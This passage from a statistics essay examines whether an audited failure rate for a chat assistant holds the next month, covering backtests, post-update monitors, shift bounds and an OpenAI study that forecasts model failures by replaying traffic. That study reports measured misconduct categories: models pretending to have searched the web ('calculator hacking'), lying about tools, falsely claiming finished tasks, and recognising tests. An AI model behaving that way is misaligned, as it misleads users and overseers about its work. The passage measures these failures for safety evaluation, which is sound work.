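| All conversations are independent draws from one process | 51.5 to 58.5 |
| Months are exchangeable and roughly normal | 24 to 86 |
| Months vary normally around a straight line | 34 to 104 |

All three rows use the same figures. A provider that had promised fewer than 90 failures per 100,000 could cite either of the top two rows as support, while a customer could cite the bottom row against the provider.

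If the provider replaced the model once between May and October, the standard deviation of 11 includes the effect of that replacement, so the interval partly allows for another change of about the same size. It does not allow for kinds of change that did not occur in those months, such as giving the assistant access to users' bank accounts.

### Two Novembers with the same October

More past data would not remove this last difficulty. Behera and Payal (2026) state the problem as a theorem in *Post-Audit Mirage*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They imagine two worlds, one where the system will be safe after the audit and one where it will be harmful. Each possible audit record has the same probability in both worlds. The auditor uses a rule to decide from the record whether to deploy the system, hold it back, or abstain.

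The proof is short. The rule has the same input in both worlds, so it deploys with the same probability $p$ in both, holds with the same probability $q$ and abstains with the same probability $r$. This remains true if the rule also tosses a coin. Deploying is a mistake in the harmful world, and it happens there with probability $p$. Holding is a mistake in the safe world, and it happens there with probability $q$. Since $p+q=1-r$, the larger of the two must be at least half of that:

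$$\max(p,q)\ge\frac{1-r}{2}$$

A rule that abstains 20 per cent of the time therefore errs at least 40 per cent of the time in one of the worlds. A rule that never abstains or answers at random is certain to be wrong in one of them. Only a rule that always abstains is guaranteed to make no mistakes.

In one example, a hospital tests a rule that gives on-call clinicians temporary permission to export records, and finds no violations. Every permission might expire before the next shift, in which case the rule is safe. But a separate program might keep renewing some of them, and a later routing change might then send more records of a small patient group through those open sessions, causing harm. The audit record doesn't include the renewal or routing settings, so it is the same in both cases.

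The October audit has the same limitation. All 2,000,000 conversations, and those from the five months before, are consistent both with a November in which nothing changes and with one in which a faulty update goes out on the third. If the update left no trace in October, no analysis of the logs can tell which will happen.

Behera and Payal present the theorem as a direct application of standard arguments. It concerns the worse of two worlds and does not address how likely the harmful one is. An auditor who thinks a faulty update is very unlikely can reasonably approve the system, but her reason for doing so comes from outside the record. She can also add to the record. In the hospital example, checking the live system's settings would have distinguished the two worlds. In the October audit, a written commitment from the provider to leave the model and system prompt unchanged until December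 would rule out some of the ways November could be harmful, if the provider keeps it.

Behera and Payal also turned the argument into a benchmark of 272 pairs of simulated worlds. An AI agent changes access rules in 100 pairs, replaces a schedule in another 100, and changes how a shared server handles requests in the remaining 72. Each pair runs through 50 rounds of updates. All 13,600 public records matched byte for byte within their pairs, and nine decision rules that saw only those records made the same choices in both worlds. This was guaranteed, because the software refuses to create a pair whose records differ. The result confirms that the correct answers did not leak to the decision rules, but it does not show how often such pairs occur in real deployments.

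The simulations also tested a possible remedy, a monitor that checks new outcomes after the update, each labelled as harmful or not and assigned to a user group. The monitor computes a range for each group's harm rate. It approves the update if every group's upper limit is at or below 15 per cent, and holds it back if any group's lower limit is above 15 per cent. Otherwise, it reports an inconclusive result.

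Checking the results after every new outcome creates many chances for a false alarm or a false approval. To keep the total risk at $\alpha$ = 5 per cent, the monitor gives each check a share of it. With $G$ groups, the share for a group's $n$th outcome, and the resulting margin on either side of the observed rate, are

$$\alpha_{g,n}=\frac{\alpha}{G\,n(n+1)},\qquad \text{margin}=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha_{g,n})}{2n}}$$

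The fractions $1/(n(n+1))$ add up to 1 over all $n$, so the shares never total more than 5 per cent, however long the monitor runs.

On the 272 pairs, the monitor distinguished harmful worlds from safe ones, which the audit records could not do. Behera and Payal simulated 20 streams of outcomes per world and counted a world as correct if at least 16 streams led to the right decision. After 1,000 outcomes, the monitor had correctly held back 63 per cent of the harmful worlds but had not approved any of the safe ones. After 5,000, every harmful and safe world counted as correct, and at the final check after 20,000, the monitor had approved none of the harmful worlds.

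The original monitor did much worse on deliberately harder tests. These combined three distances from the 15 per cent threshold, three sizes for the rare group and two levels of missing data, for a total of 18 settings. The monitor met the study's standard for reliable decisions within 20,000 outcomes in only four of them. A tighter method, also valid for continuous checking, met it in nine. Across all 18 settings, the original monitor had still not reached a decision by the end of about 70 per cent of streams.

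A threshold of 15 per cent is also far above the rates in the October audit. Even with a single group and no failures, the monitor's formula would need almost 19 million outcomes, more than nine months of the assistant's traffic, to bring the upper limit down to one in a thousand. Tighter formulas for rare events would need far fewer, but even a single check by the binomial method takes about 3,000 readings with no failures.

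The monitor's guarantee still depends on part of the assumption it was meant to replace. Outcomes must be independent, each group's harm rate must be stable, the list of groups must be complete and fixed in advance, missing outcomes must be no more likely to be harmful than the others, and the population of interest must not change. If those in charge declare that one of these conditions has failed, the monitor gives no decision, but it cannot detect an undeclared failure. In the October example, readings from the first week of November would show whether an update on the third had caused trouble, but applying them to the rest of November would again require the rest to be like the first week. These outcomes can also be collected only after people have used the updated system.

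### Whether to assume a superpopulation at all

Statisticians have argued for decades over whether it makes sense to treat a complete set of data as a sample from something larger. Those in favour appeal to the purpose of the work. Graubard and Korn observe that scientific users of surveys usually care more about the mechanism behind the data than about the particular finite population. Deming's analytic studies have the same aim. If an auditor declines to say anything about November, the forecast is left to people who know less about the system than she does.

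Defenders also hold that the assumption can become a model with parts that data can inform. A reader asked the statistician Andrew Gelman why year-to-year variation should matter for predictions about future cases, if one already assumes a random process behind the data. He replied that variation among units within a year is not the same as variation in a unit from one year to the next. With a multilevel model, which has separate terms for the two, he and a co-author had turned a rather philosophical question, what inference means when someone has observed the entire population, into a technical one about variances. For the assistant, a simple version is

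$$p_m=\theta+a_m+e_m$$

where $p_m$ is the failure rate in month $m$, $a_m$ is the effect of whatever its conversations have in common, and $e_m$ is the chance variation of independent conversations. In the six-month example, $e_m$ has a standard deviation of 1.7 and $a_m$ one of about 10.9. Anyone who disputes the forecast can point to the term they think is wrong.

A forecast for November needs a model, because a random sample can't include conversations that haven't happened yet. *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm*, an article on Statistics Canada's website, leaves time series such as this out of its examples because the need for models is already well established there. The usual objection to models is that they are all wrong, and that a wrong model gives wrong conclusions. The article calls this reasoning plausible but too simple.

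The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the Bureau of Standards that Deming wrote about, has drawn the same distinction for AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Its publication AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the questions in the set, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks.

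NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, explains that intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they allow for the choice of questions. Two models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark even when the evidence is too weak to show a difference on similar questions. The simplest common method averages the scores and calculates a margin of error from their spread across questions. Its intervals are valid for generalized accuracy but wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy. If an evaluator reports one figure without saying which kind of accuracy it estimates, readers can't tell which interval is right.

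Keller and colleagues recommend a model that gives each question its own difficulty and separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83 per cent on each of two sets of reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and the other about logical arguments. Their answers to any one question were more consistent on the tables set, but their performance also varied more from question to question. Two equal averages can therefore have different sources of uncertainty, just as 55 failures per 100,000 could come from six similar months or six very different ones.

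In the October audit, the log corresponds to the benchmark, and the process that produced the log corresponds to the wider set of questions. Generalized accuracy covers new questions similar to the old ones, but November may bring different kinds of questions, so neither benchmark accuracy nor generalized accuracy is a forecast. NIST acknowledges that its preferred models rely on more assumptions than simple averages do, but says the models provide some ways to check those assumptions.

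Critics reply that the larger population often does not exist. In 1995 the statistician Richard Berk, with Bruce Western and Robert Weiss, discussed data sets that nobody can collect a second time, which they called "apparent populations", and suggested a Bayesian treatment in place of the usual inference. Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, go further, using the example of a shelter for victims of domestic violence. A researcher who knows how many current residents want restraining orders has a complete answer for those residents. To generalize beyond them, she might treat them as a random sample from all the residents that social processes "could have produced". Berk and Freedman object that this population is imaginary and that nobody drew a sample from it, so inferences to it are "also imaginary".

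They argue that anyone who uses the standard formulas in this way is making factual claims about the world. For the shelter, the formulas require that one admission not affect the next and that the chance of admission stay constant. But domestic violence varies by season, and staff who have had trouble with one resident may turn away others like her.

Even a small violation of the independence assumption can make the usual standard error much too small. Berk and Freedman imagine a probation officer who cites people for breaking the rules. After citing someone, the officer has a 50 per cent chance of citing the next person; otherwise the chance is 10 per cent. If the officer cites 17 of 100 people, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.038, but the correct value is 0.058, about 50 per cent more. An analyst could notice this pattern by comparing neighbouring cases. In a second version,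 the chance of a citation depends on one of the last four cases, chosen at random. The correct standard error is then 0.062, but the correlation between neighbouring cases drops from about 0.40 to 0.12, which is hard to detect among 100 cases.

Users of a chat assistant could create the same kind of dependence. Someone who gets a forbidden answer may ask for more, or post the wording where others will copy it. This affects any claim that treats October's conversations as independent evidence about the process. The October bound still holds because it depends only on the auditor's random numbers.

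The six-month example gives some support to each side. As the defenders would expect, the monthly figures showed that the assumption of independence was false and made it possible to measure how much the months varied. But the upper limit was 86 or 104, depending on whether the model assumed a stable level or a trend, and six figures were too few to decide between them. With October alone, there would be no variation between months to model, and the critics would be right to call the population imaginary. A claim about November would then depend entirely on knowledge of the provider's plans and its users.

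Berk and Freedman recommend actually repeating a study instead of reasoning about hypothetical repetitions. A result from one place or time can serve as a forecast for another, and a correct forecast is strong evidence for the model behind it. They consider splitting one data set in two and predicting one part from the other a weaker test, because both parts come from the same study. If the auditor split the October log at random, she could predict either half very well from the other, regardless of what November's traffic looked like. She would do better to write down her forecast for November before the month begins and then compare it with what happens.

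## Testing the extension against real traffic

An auditor with several months of logs can run a *backtest*. She applies bounds or forecasts from earlier periods to later periods whose outcomes she can now check, and counts how often they were too low.

### Running a backtest

She works through the months in order:

1. Compute the bound for the first month, using only information that existed at the end of that month.
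2. Find the failure rate in the second month. If it is above the bound, record a miss.
3. Repeat with the second and third months, and so on to the end of the logs.
4. Report the number of misses, the number of pairs, and the distance between each bound and the outcome.

She has to choose the rule for computing the bound before she looks at any outcome. She might use last month's bound, the highest of the last three, or an average plus a margin. If she tries them all on the same logs, one will probably fit well by luck. She should also freeze the forecasts by leaving a hash of them with the client, as she did with the list of conversations. Even then, someone at the provider may remember which past months went badly, which is another reason to forecast a month that has not begun.

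In the six fully labelled months from May to October, the rates were 40, 55, 48, 70, 52 and 65 per 100,000. Full labelling leaves no sampling error, so each month's bound is its own rate. The previous month's bound was too low in June, August and October, three of the five months on which it could be tested. This is about what one should expect if months are exchangeable, because the next month's rate is then as likely to be higher than the last as lower.

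With random samples of 3,000 conversations, the same backtest would record no misses, because even a clean sample gives a bound of 99.7 per 100,000, which is higher than the rate in the worst of the six months. But the bounds would pass only because they are loose, and if the usual rate doubled, it would exceed a bound based on a clean sample. The auditor should therefore report the distances as well as the misses.

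The later month's rate is usually an estimate too. Suppose November's true rate is 70 per 100,000, well below October's bound. About 35 per cent of the time, a November sample of 3,000 would contain three or more failures, which would put the sample rate above the bound and look like a miss. The auditor could count a miss only when November's lower confidence limit is above October's bound, but with samples this small she would overlook many real misses.

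The main limitation is that six months give only five pairs. If the pairs were independent and none were a miss, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of a miss would be 45 per cent, from solving $(1-q)^5=0.05$. A full year gives eleven pairs and a bound of 24 per cent. To show that misses happen at most 5 per cent of the time, she would need 59 pairs without a miss, or five years of monthly logs. The pairs are also not independent, because consecutive pairs share a month. For example, August's high rate exceeded the bound from July and also raised the bound for September, which made it easier to meet.

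Weekly pairs are more plentiful, but they test a forecast for next week, which is likely to be easier than one for next month.

### Old conversations answered by a new model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested a more ambitious forecast on ChatGPT traffic. They wanted to predict, before a new model's release, how often it would fail.

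The study picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. For each message, it keeps the *prefix*, which is the conversation up to and including that message, and deletes everything after it. The new model then writes the next reply. A language model grader checks the reply for each of 20 kinds of failure, and the share of failing replies is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks real replies from the new model. The unit is a single reply, so the study gives rates per 100,000 replies.

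Eleven of the 20 categories cover forbidden content, such as hate, harassment or help with violent crime. Eight cover conduct, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The last is "evaluation awareness", where the model writes in its reasoning that someone is testing it.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four successive models in the GPT-5 series, all versions that reason before answering. Williams and colleagues took about 700,000 from GPT-5.4's traffic between 12 and 26 March 2026, and about 200,000 from each of the three earlier models. OpenAI released all four models within seven months. A provider with that schedule would have only a few monthly pairs in which the model stayed the same.

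The sampling frame included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, anything with a file attached, and all traffic from the enterprise product, the API (through which other companies build on the models) and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Because the forecasts and the outcomes both came from this filtered traffic, their agreement is not evidence of how often the models failed for business customers or on uploaded documents.

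### The registration and its corrections

OpenAI published a first set of forecasts in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. It estimated that 99.9534 per cent of replies would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. It expected fewer in practice, because the estimate ignored the other safeguards around the model. Williams and colleagues later measured 63 per 100,000 in real traffic. They had changed their pipeline in the meantime, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

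The researchers also publicly registered their forecasts, hypotheses and statistical tests. They filed the first version on 6 March 2026 and say it preceded the release, although the system card is dated 5 March. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the measurement period did not begin until 12 March.

After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. The outcomes already existed, but the team reports that no member looked at them until the next day. The researchers therefore made the main forecasts after deployment, but without seeing the outcomes.

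After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing their forecasts with. One was a programming error, and correcting it strengthened a rival method. The other was a typo in the previous model's rate of invented facts, which they had registered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The true rate for GPT-5.4 was 322, so the typo had made the old rate look like a much worse guide than it was.

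The table shows how the results changed. "Old rate" means assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 had. "Challenging prompts" is a forecast based on OpenAI's usual test set of real prompts that had made earlier models fail, which covers nine categories.

| Version of the analysis | Simulation better than old rate | Simulation better than challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9 categories, p = 0.13 |
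| Forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues say that the last result in the right-hand column should not count as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Publishing all three rows lets readers judge for themselves, which they could not do if an auditor kept only her final spreadsheet.

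### How the forecasts did

The p-values come from a score that penalises a forecast for being surprised. If a category had $K$ failures among $N$ replies and the forecast rate was $p$, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

A lower score is better, and forecasting the true rate gives the lowest score on average. For each category, the researchers subtracted the rival's score from the simulation's, and then they averaged the differences. If neither method were better, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. They therefore recomputed the average with every possible combination of signs and counted how often it favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the actual average did. When the rival was the old rate, this happened in 66 per cent of the combinations, so the study does not support the claim that the simulation was better overall.

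Common failures dominate this score. The simulation did much worse than the old rate on invented facts and much better on lying about tools, and the two differences almost cancel. Most of the remaining deficit comes from one category, "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the researchers observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. The forecast was also wrong about the direction, since it predicted a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 and the rate instead tripled.

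Across three releases and 20 categories, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The rates ranged from about one to several hundred per 100,000, so a forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing which failures are common. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published category rates give a correlation with observed rates of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old rates. The 60 forecasts are not independent tests, because they come from three releases and a shared pipeline. The researchers made only the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 without knowing the outcomes.

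OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post that accompanied the study, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. The old rates had about the same median error for GPT-5.4, but their largest error was a factor of about five, compared with 21 for the simulation.

The simulation was more useful when rates changed a lot. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 of the 20 categories, and the simulation had the smaller error in eight of them. It had the smaller error in only three of the nine categories that changed less. The simulation was also good at predicting the direction of large changes. Over the three releases, there were 13 cases where the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation's predicted direction was correct in 12 of them, while predictions from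 the challenging prompts were correct in seven.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the first of these figures as 92 per cent but did not mention the failure to beat the old rate. The 92 per cent applies to cases selected by their outcome, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change by half. Across all 27 forbidden-content cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts were right in 16. Three of the challenging prompts' mistakes were ties. No model had produced extremist content on that test set, so the set predicted no change.

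### When the model and the traffic both change

The old-rate forecast is the closest the study comes to applying the October bound to November, and the published figures are enough for a rough backtest. If an auditor had computed a 95 per cent upper bound for each of GPT-5.2's rates from 200,000 replies, GPT-5.4's observed rate would have exceeded that bound in eight of the 20 categories. She should have expected this in only one or two categories if the two periods had differed only by chance.

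These misses do not measure input shift, because OpenAI replaced the model between the two periods and the traffic changed as well. The old sample ended on 31 January and the new one began on 12 March. More extremist replies could mean that GPT-5.4 refused less often, that more people asked for such material, or both. A stable rate is just as ambiguous, because a safer model could have received riskier requests.

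To isolate the effect of the inputs, one has to keep the model fixed. Williams and colleagues did this by also having GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own traffic. Write $r(5.4\to5.2)$ for its failure rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes, $r(5.4\to5.4)$ for its rate on its own prefixes in the same simulation, and $r(5.4)$ for its rate in real use. The error of the forecast is then the product of two ratios:

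$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{shifted prefixes}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{simulation error}}$$

The first ratio compares old and new prefixes with everything else the same. The second compares simulated and real replies to the same traffic, so it would be close to 1 if the simulation were faithful. If one ratio is above 1 and the other below, the errors partly cancel.

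The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the simulation must have contributed at least a factor of eight.

This is encouraging for anyone who has to rely on old inputs, but the figure of 2.5 is only the largest shift seen among 20 categories in one comparison. A larger shift could follow a new product feature or a change in who uses the service. OpenAI warns that the method depends on the mix of conversations it replays, and that product changes, world events and seasons can alter that mix.

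The prefixes also include earlier replies from whichever model was running, so the first ratio combines changes in users with changes in those replies. The simulation, meanwhile, stops after one reply, so it leaves out any change in what users do next. The researchers tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

They suspect that most of the simulation error arose because they generated replies with different software from the live service, a difference they have since corrected. Tools are harder to simulate. When a model searches the web or edits files, the results depend on the state of the world at the time, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had a second language model imitate the tools, in a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions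 by OpenAI employees. When the imitating model had no extra information, another model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code, past tool results and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

A simulation would also mislead if the model recognised it as a test and behaved better than usual. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled simulated ones as tests about as often as real ones (5.1 per cent compared with 5.4 per cent), while it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of conventional tests correctly.

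### Changes from week to week

Williams and colleagues also tracked weekly failure rates while the same model remained in service. In the median category, the rates varied more within one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next. Among the largest variations, the changes between models were greater.

OpenAI updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during these periods, so some of the weekly variation comes from changes in how the model responded, even though its name stayed the same. The study can't separate these changes from shifts in the inputs. It therefore doesn't show that changes in traffic alone can move failure rates as much as a new model does.

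Chance may also account for some of it. GPT-5's 200,000 conversations came from about 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week if spread evenly. A failure with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would then appear less than once a week on average, and its measured weekly rate would fluctuate even if the true rate stayed the same.

The October auditor could avoid the first difficulty by having one frozen version of the assistant answer a sample of prefixes from every week. Any week-to-week change in the replies beyond chance would then come from the prefixes. She could also compare those replies with the logged ones to see what the updates had done, provided the frozen version reproduced the live service well enough.

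The researchers conclude that it may be best to replay only the most recent traffic, though they used a longer window. OpenAI later made the same kind of forecast for GPT-5.5 from recent GPT-5.4 conversations. Each such release can add another pair to the backtest if someone publishes the outcome.

### Failures that nobody had listed

The 20 categories describe already known failures. Williams and colleagues also ran automated checks for new kinds of misconduct on the 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's real traffic, and found none. They had calculated in advance how common a new kind could be and still go undetected.

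They assumed that the checks would notice any new kind of failure that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new kinds. To keep the total risk of missing one at 5 per cent, they allowed each kind a risk of 0.5 per cent. The threshold is then the rate $\theta$ at which a failure would appear fewer than ten times with that probability:

$$P\left(\text{Binomial}(700{,}000,\,\theta)\le 9\right)=0.005$$

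For events this rare, the answer depends almost entirely on the expected number of cases. If 20 cases are expected, the probability of seeing nine or fewer is 0.5 per cent. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives a threshold of about 2.9 per 100,000. In a month like October, a failure exactly at the threshold would occur about 57 times in 2,000,000 conversations, if each conversation counted as one item.

If the checks could detect a new failure from a single case, and only one kind of failure were in question, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.43 per 100,000. Most of the difference comes from needing ten cases.

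The assumption about the checks is the weakest part. The evidence for it is that the checks would have caught calculator hacking when it first appeared in GPT-5.1, had OpenAI run them on a simulation at the time. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited, since it concerns one fairly common failure. If the checks recognised only half the cases of a subtler failure, its threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000, and if they recognised none, there would be no threshold.

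Random selection justifies the binomial calculation for the eligible traffic in that fortnight in March, but not for April's.

The simulation run before a release has a similar limit. OpenAI does not expect it to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and recommends adversarial testing for failures that are rare but severe.

### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside auditors rarely have access to a provider's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators had offered people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish the transcripts. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations.

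On average, the resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would fail less often in a given category, they were right 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

This comparison better isolates the effect of inputs than the old-rate comparison does, because the same models answered both sets of prefixes. Forecasts based on conversations that were two to three years old, from a different group of people, were clearly worse than those based on recent conversations, but not useless. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the conversations' age from the effect of using people who volunteer for a public dataset.

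The average also hides large differences between categories. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran a similar test on five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65, and 95 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11. They singled out six categories that mostly concern work with tools or long tasks, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a job. Errors in those categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest.

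The likely reason is a *coverage gap*, a kind of input that occurs in the target traffic but is missing from the conversations the auditor has. About two thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting. Few of the users were asking an assistant to do a long task with tools, as people do now. Reading more WildChat conversations would make the estimates for short chats more precise, but would reveal little about failures that occur only in longer tasks.

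Outside auditors also usually cannot see the model's reasoning, which helps a grader tell an honest mistake from an invented fact. In the main study, the average error for the conduct categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 without the reasoning, but this difference could be due to chance.

### Changing topics and users

Usage studies show that the inputs to these services change over time. Chatterji and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that the share of consumer messages unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent in June 2024 to 73 per cent a year later. Over about the same period, the share asking for technical help fell from 12 to about 5 per cent, while the share seeking information rose from 14 to 24 per cent.

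The users changed too. About 80 per cent of active users with a recognisably male or female first name had a male name in the first months after ChatGPT launched in late 2022. By June 2025, slightly more than half had a female name. Use also grew faster in poorer countries than in rich ones.

Anthropic has tracked similar changes in its Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of its assistant Claude. Its September 2025 edition reported that the share of conversations in which people hand over a whole task with little further discussion had risen from 27 to 39 per cent in about eight months. The share of educational tasks had risen from 9 to 12 per cent.

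These figures show that one month's inputs are not interchangeable with those of a year later, but they can't be used to tell whether the failure rate rose or fell. The overall failure rate is an average of the rates for each kind of conversation, weighted by how common that kind is, and usage studies measure only the weights.

Suppose 40 in every 100,000 work conversations fail, and 80 in every 100,000 non-work conversations. If the share of non-work conversations rose from 53 to 73 per cent, the overall failure rate would rise from 61 to 69 per 100,000. If the two failure rates were swapped, the same change in use would lower the overall rate from 59 to 51. If both kinds failed equally often, the overall rate would stay the same.

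Categories this broad can also hide an important shift. Requests for a dinner recipe and questions about stopping a medicine may both count as unrelated to work, and the balance between them could change while the published share stays the same. New users may also word familiar questions differently or write in a language the assistant handles less well. An auditor has to label conversations from the growing groups to learn how these changes affect failures.

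## Limiting the effect of drift and new user groups

The October bound of 0.1 per cent applies to November only if traffic in the two months is alike. An auditor who doubts that can make the weaker assumption that traffic will change by no more than a stated limit, and calculate the highest failure rate possible under that assumption. The resulting bound is higher, but people who know the service can debate whether the limit is reasonable, and anyone can check afterwards whether November's traffic stayed within that limit.

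Start with a pure input shift. Sort the conversations into kinds, such as recipe requests or questions about drug doses. Write $P(k)$ for the share of October's traffic that belongs to kind $k$, $Q(k)$ for its share in November, and $r(k)$ for the share of its conversations that fail. Under a pure input shift $r(k)$ is the same in both months, apart from chance variation that the formulas below leave out:

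$$p_{\text{Oct}}=\sum_k P(k)\,r(k),\qquad p_{\text{Nov}}=\sum_k Q(k)\,r(k)$$

The auditor is 95 per cent confident that $p_{\text{Oct}}$ is at most 0.1 per cent. She does not know each $r(k)$, so she has to allow for all the failures being in the kinds that grow.

### Three limits on an input shift

She can limit how much more common any kind of input becomes. The ratio $w(k)=Q(k)/P(k)$ is the *likelihood ratio*. If it is at most $B$ for every kind, then

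$$p_{\text{Nov}}=\sum_k w(k)\,P(k)\,r(k)\le B\,p_{\text{Oct}}$$

With $B=3$, the November rate is at most 0.3 per cent, and it reaches that only if every kind of request that fails becomes three times as common.

Alternatively, she can limit the share of traffic that moves from one kind to another. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two months' shares. If medical questions rose from 2 to 7 per cent of traffic and no other kind grew, the distance would be 0.05. Writing $d$ for the distance,

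$$p_{\text{Nov}}-p_{\text{Oct}}=\sum_k\big(Q(k)-P(k)\big)\,r(k)\le\sum_{k:\,Q(k)>P(k)}\big(Q(k)-P(k)\big)=d$$

To get the inequality, we drop the kinds that shrink and assume that the growing kinds always fail. With $d=0.05$, the November rate is at most 5.1 per cent.

The *chi-square divergence* penalises large proportional growth:

$$\chi^2=\sum_k P(k)\,\big(w(k)-1\big)^2$$

A kind that doubles adds its own October share to this sum, while one that becomes eleven times as common adds 100 times its share. The terms $P(k)(w(k)-1)$ add up to zero, so the auditor can subtract $p_{\text{Oct}}$ from every $r(k)$ without changing the result. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

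$$p_{\text{Nov}}-p_{\text{Oct}}=\sum_k P(k)\big(w(k)-1\big)\big(r(k)-p_{\text{Oct}}\big)\le\sqrt{\chi^2\,p_{\text{Oct}}(1-p_{\text{Oct}})}$$

The last step holds because each $r(k)$ lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much these values can vary around their mean. With a divergence of at most 0.25, the rate increases by at most 1.58 percentage points, so the November rate is at most about 1.7 per cent.

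*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) derives the same formula for prediction sets. (It uses half the chi-square divergence, so 0.25 here is 0.125 in its notation.) It also shows that the worst case within such a limit reduces to a problem with two categories, here the conversations that fail and those that do not. The worst shift makes every failing conversation more common by the same factor, which is 3 under the likelihood-ratio limit, about 17 under the chi-square limit and 51 under the total variation limit.

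The order of the three bounds depends on how rare failures are:

| October rate | No kind more than 3 times as common | Chi-square at most 0.25 | Total variation at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 25% | 15% |
| 1% | 3% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.51% | 5.01% |

A limit on total variation allows any failure rate to rise by up to the same number of percentage points, however small the rate. Adding five points raises a rate of 10 per cent by half, but multiplies a rate of 0.1 per cent by 51. A limit on the likelihood ratio restricts the factor by which a rate can grow, so a small rate stays small. The table also shows that if the auditor read enough to lower the October bound tenfold, the likelihood-ratio bound for November would fall tenfold too, but the total variation bound would hardly change.

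Similar-looking limits can give different results under different measures of distance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_k Q(k)\ln w(k)$, is about half the chi-square divergence when changes are small. A limit of 0.125 is therefore roughly equivalent to the chi-square limit of 0.25 for small changes, but it would allow a November rate of 4.4 per cent. According to *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016), the difference arises because a quadratic penalty makes it hard to put great weight on a few small categories, whereas the Kullback–Leibler penalty permits it. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) uses the Hellinger distance instead, which gave the first informative certificate of this type for ImageNet, a very large image collection.

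### How much shift a tolerance allows

The same formulas also give the *break-even shift*, which is the largest change in traffic that keeps the bound on the failure rate within the provider's tolerance. If the provider can tolerate a failure rate of 0.5 per cent in November, the break-even shift is a likelihood ratio of 5, a chi-square divergence of 0.016 or a total variation distance of 0.004.

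Two monthly logs from an unchanged process could differ by a total variation distance of more than 0.004, which corresponds to 8,000 conversations out of 2,000,000. If the provider sorts its traffic into 200 equally common kinds, each has about 10,000 conversations a month. Even if nothing changes and conversations are independent, chance makes each count differ by about 113 on average from one month to the next. The distance between the two logs would then be about 0.0056, so no provider could promise to keep it below 0.004 with categories this fine.

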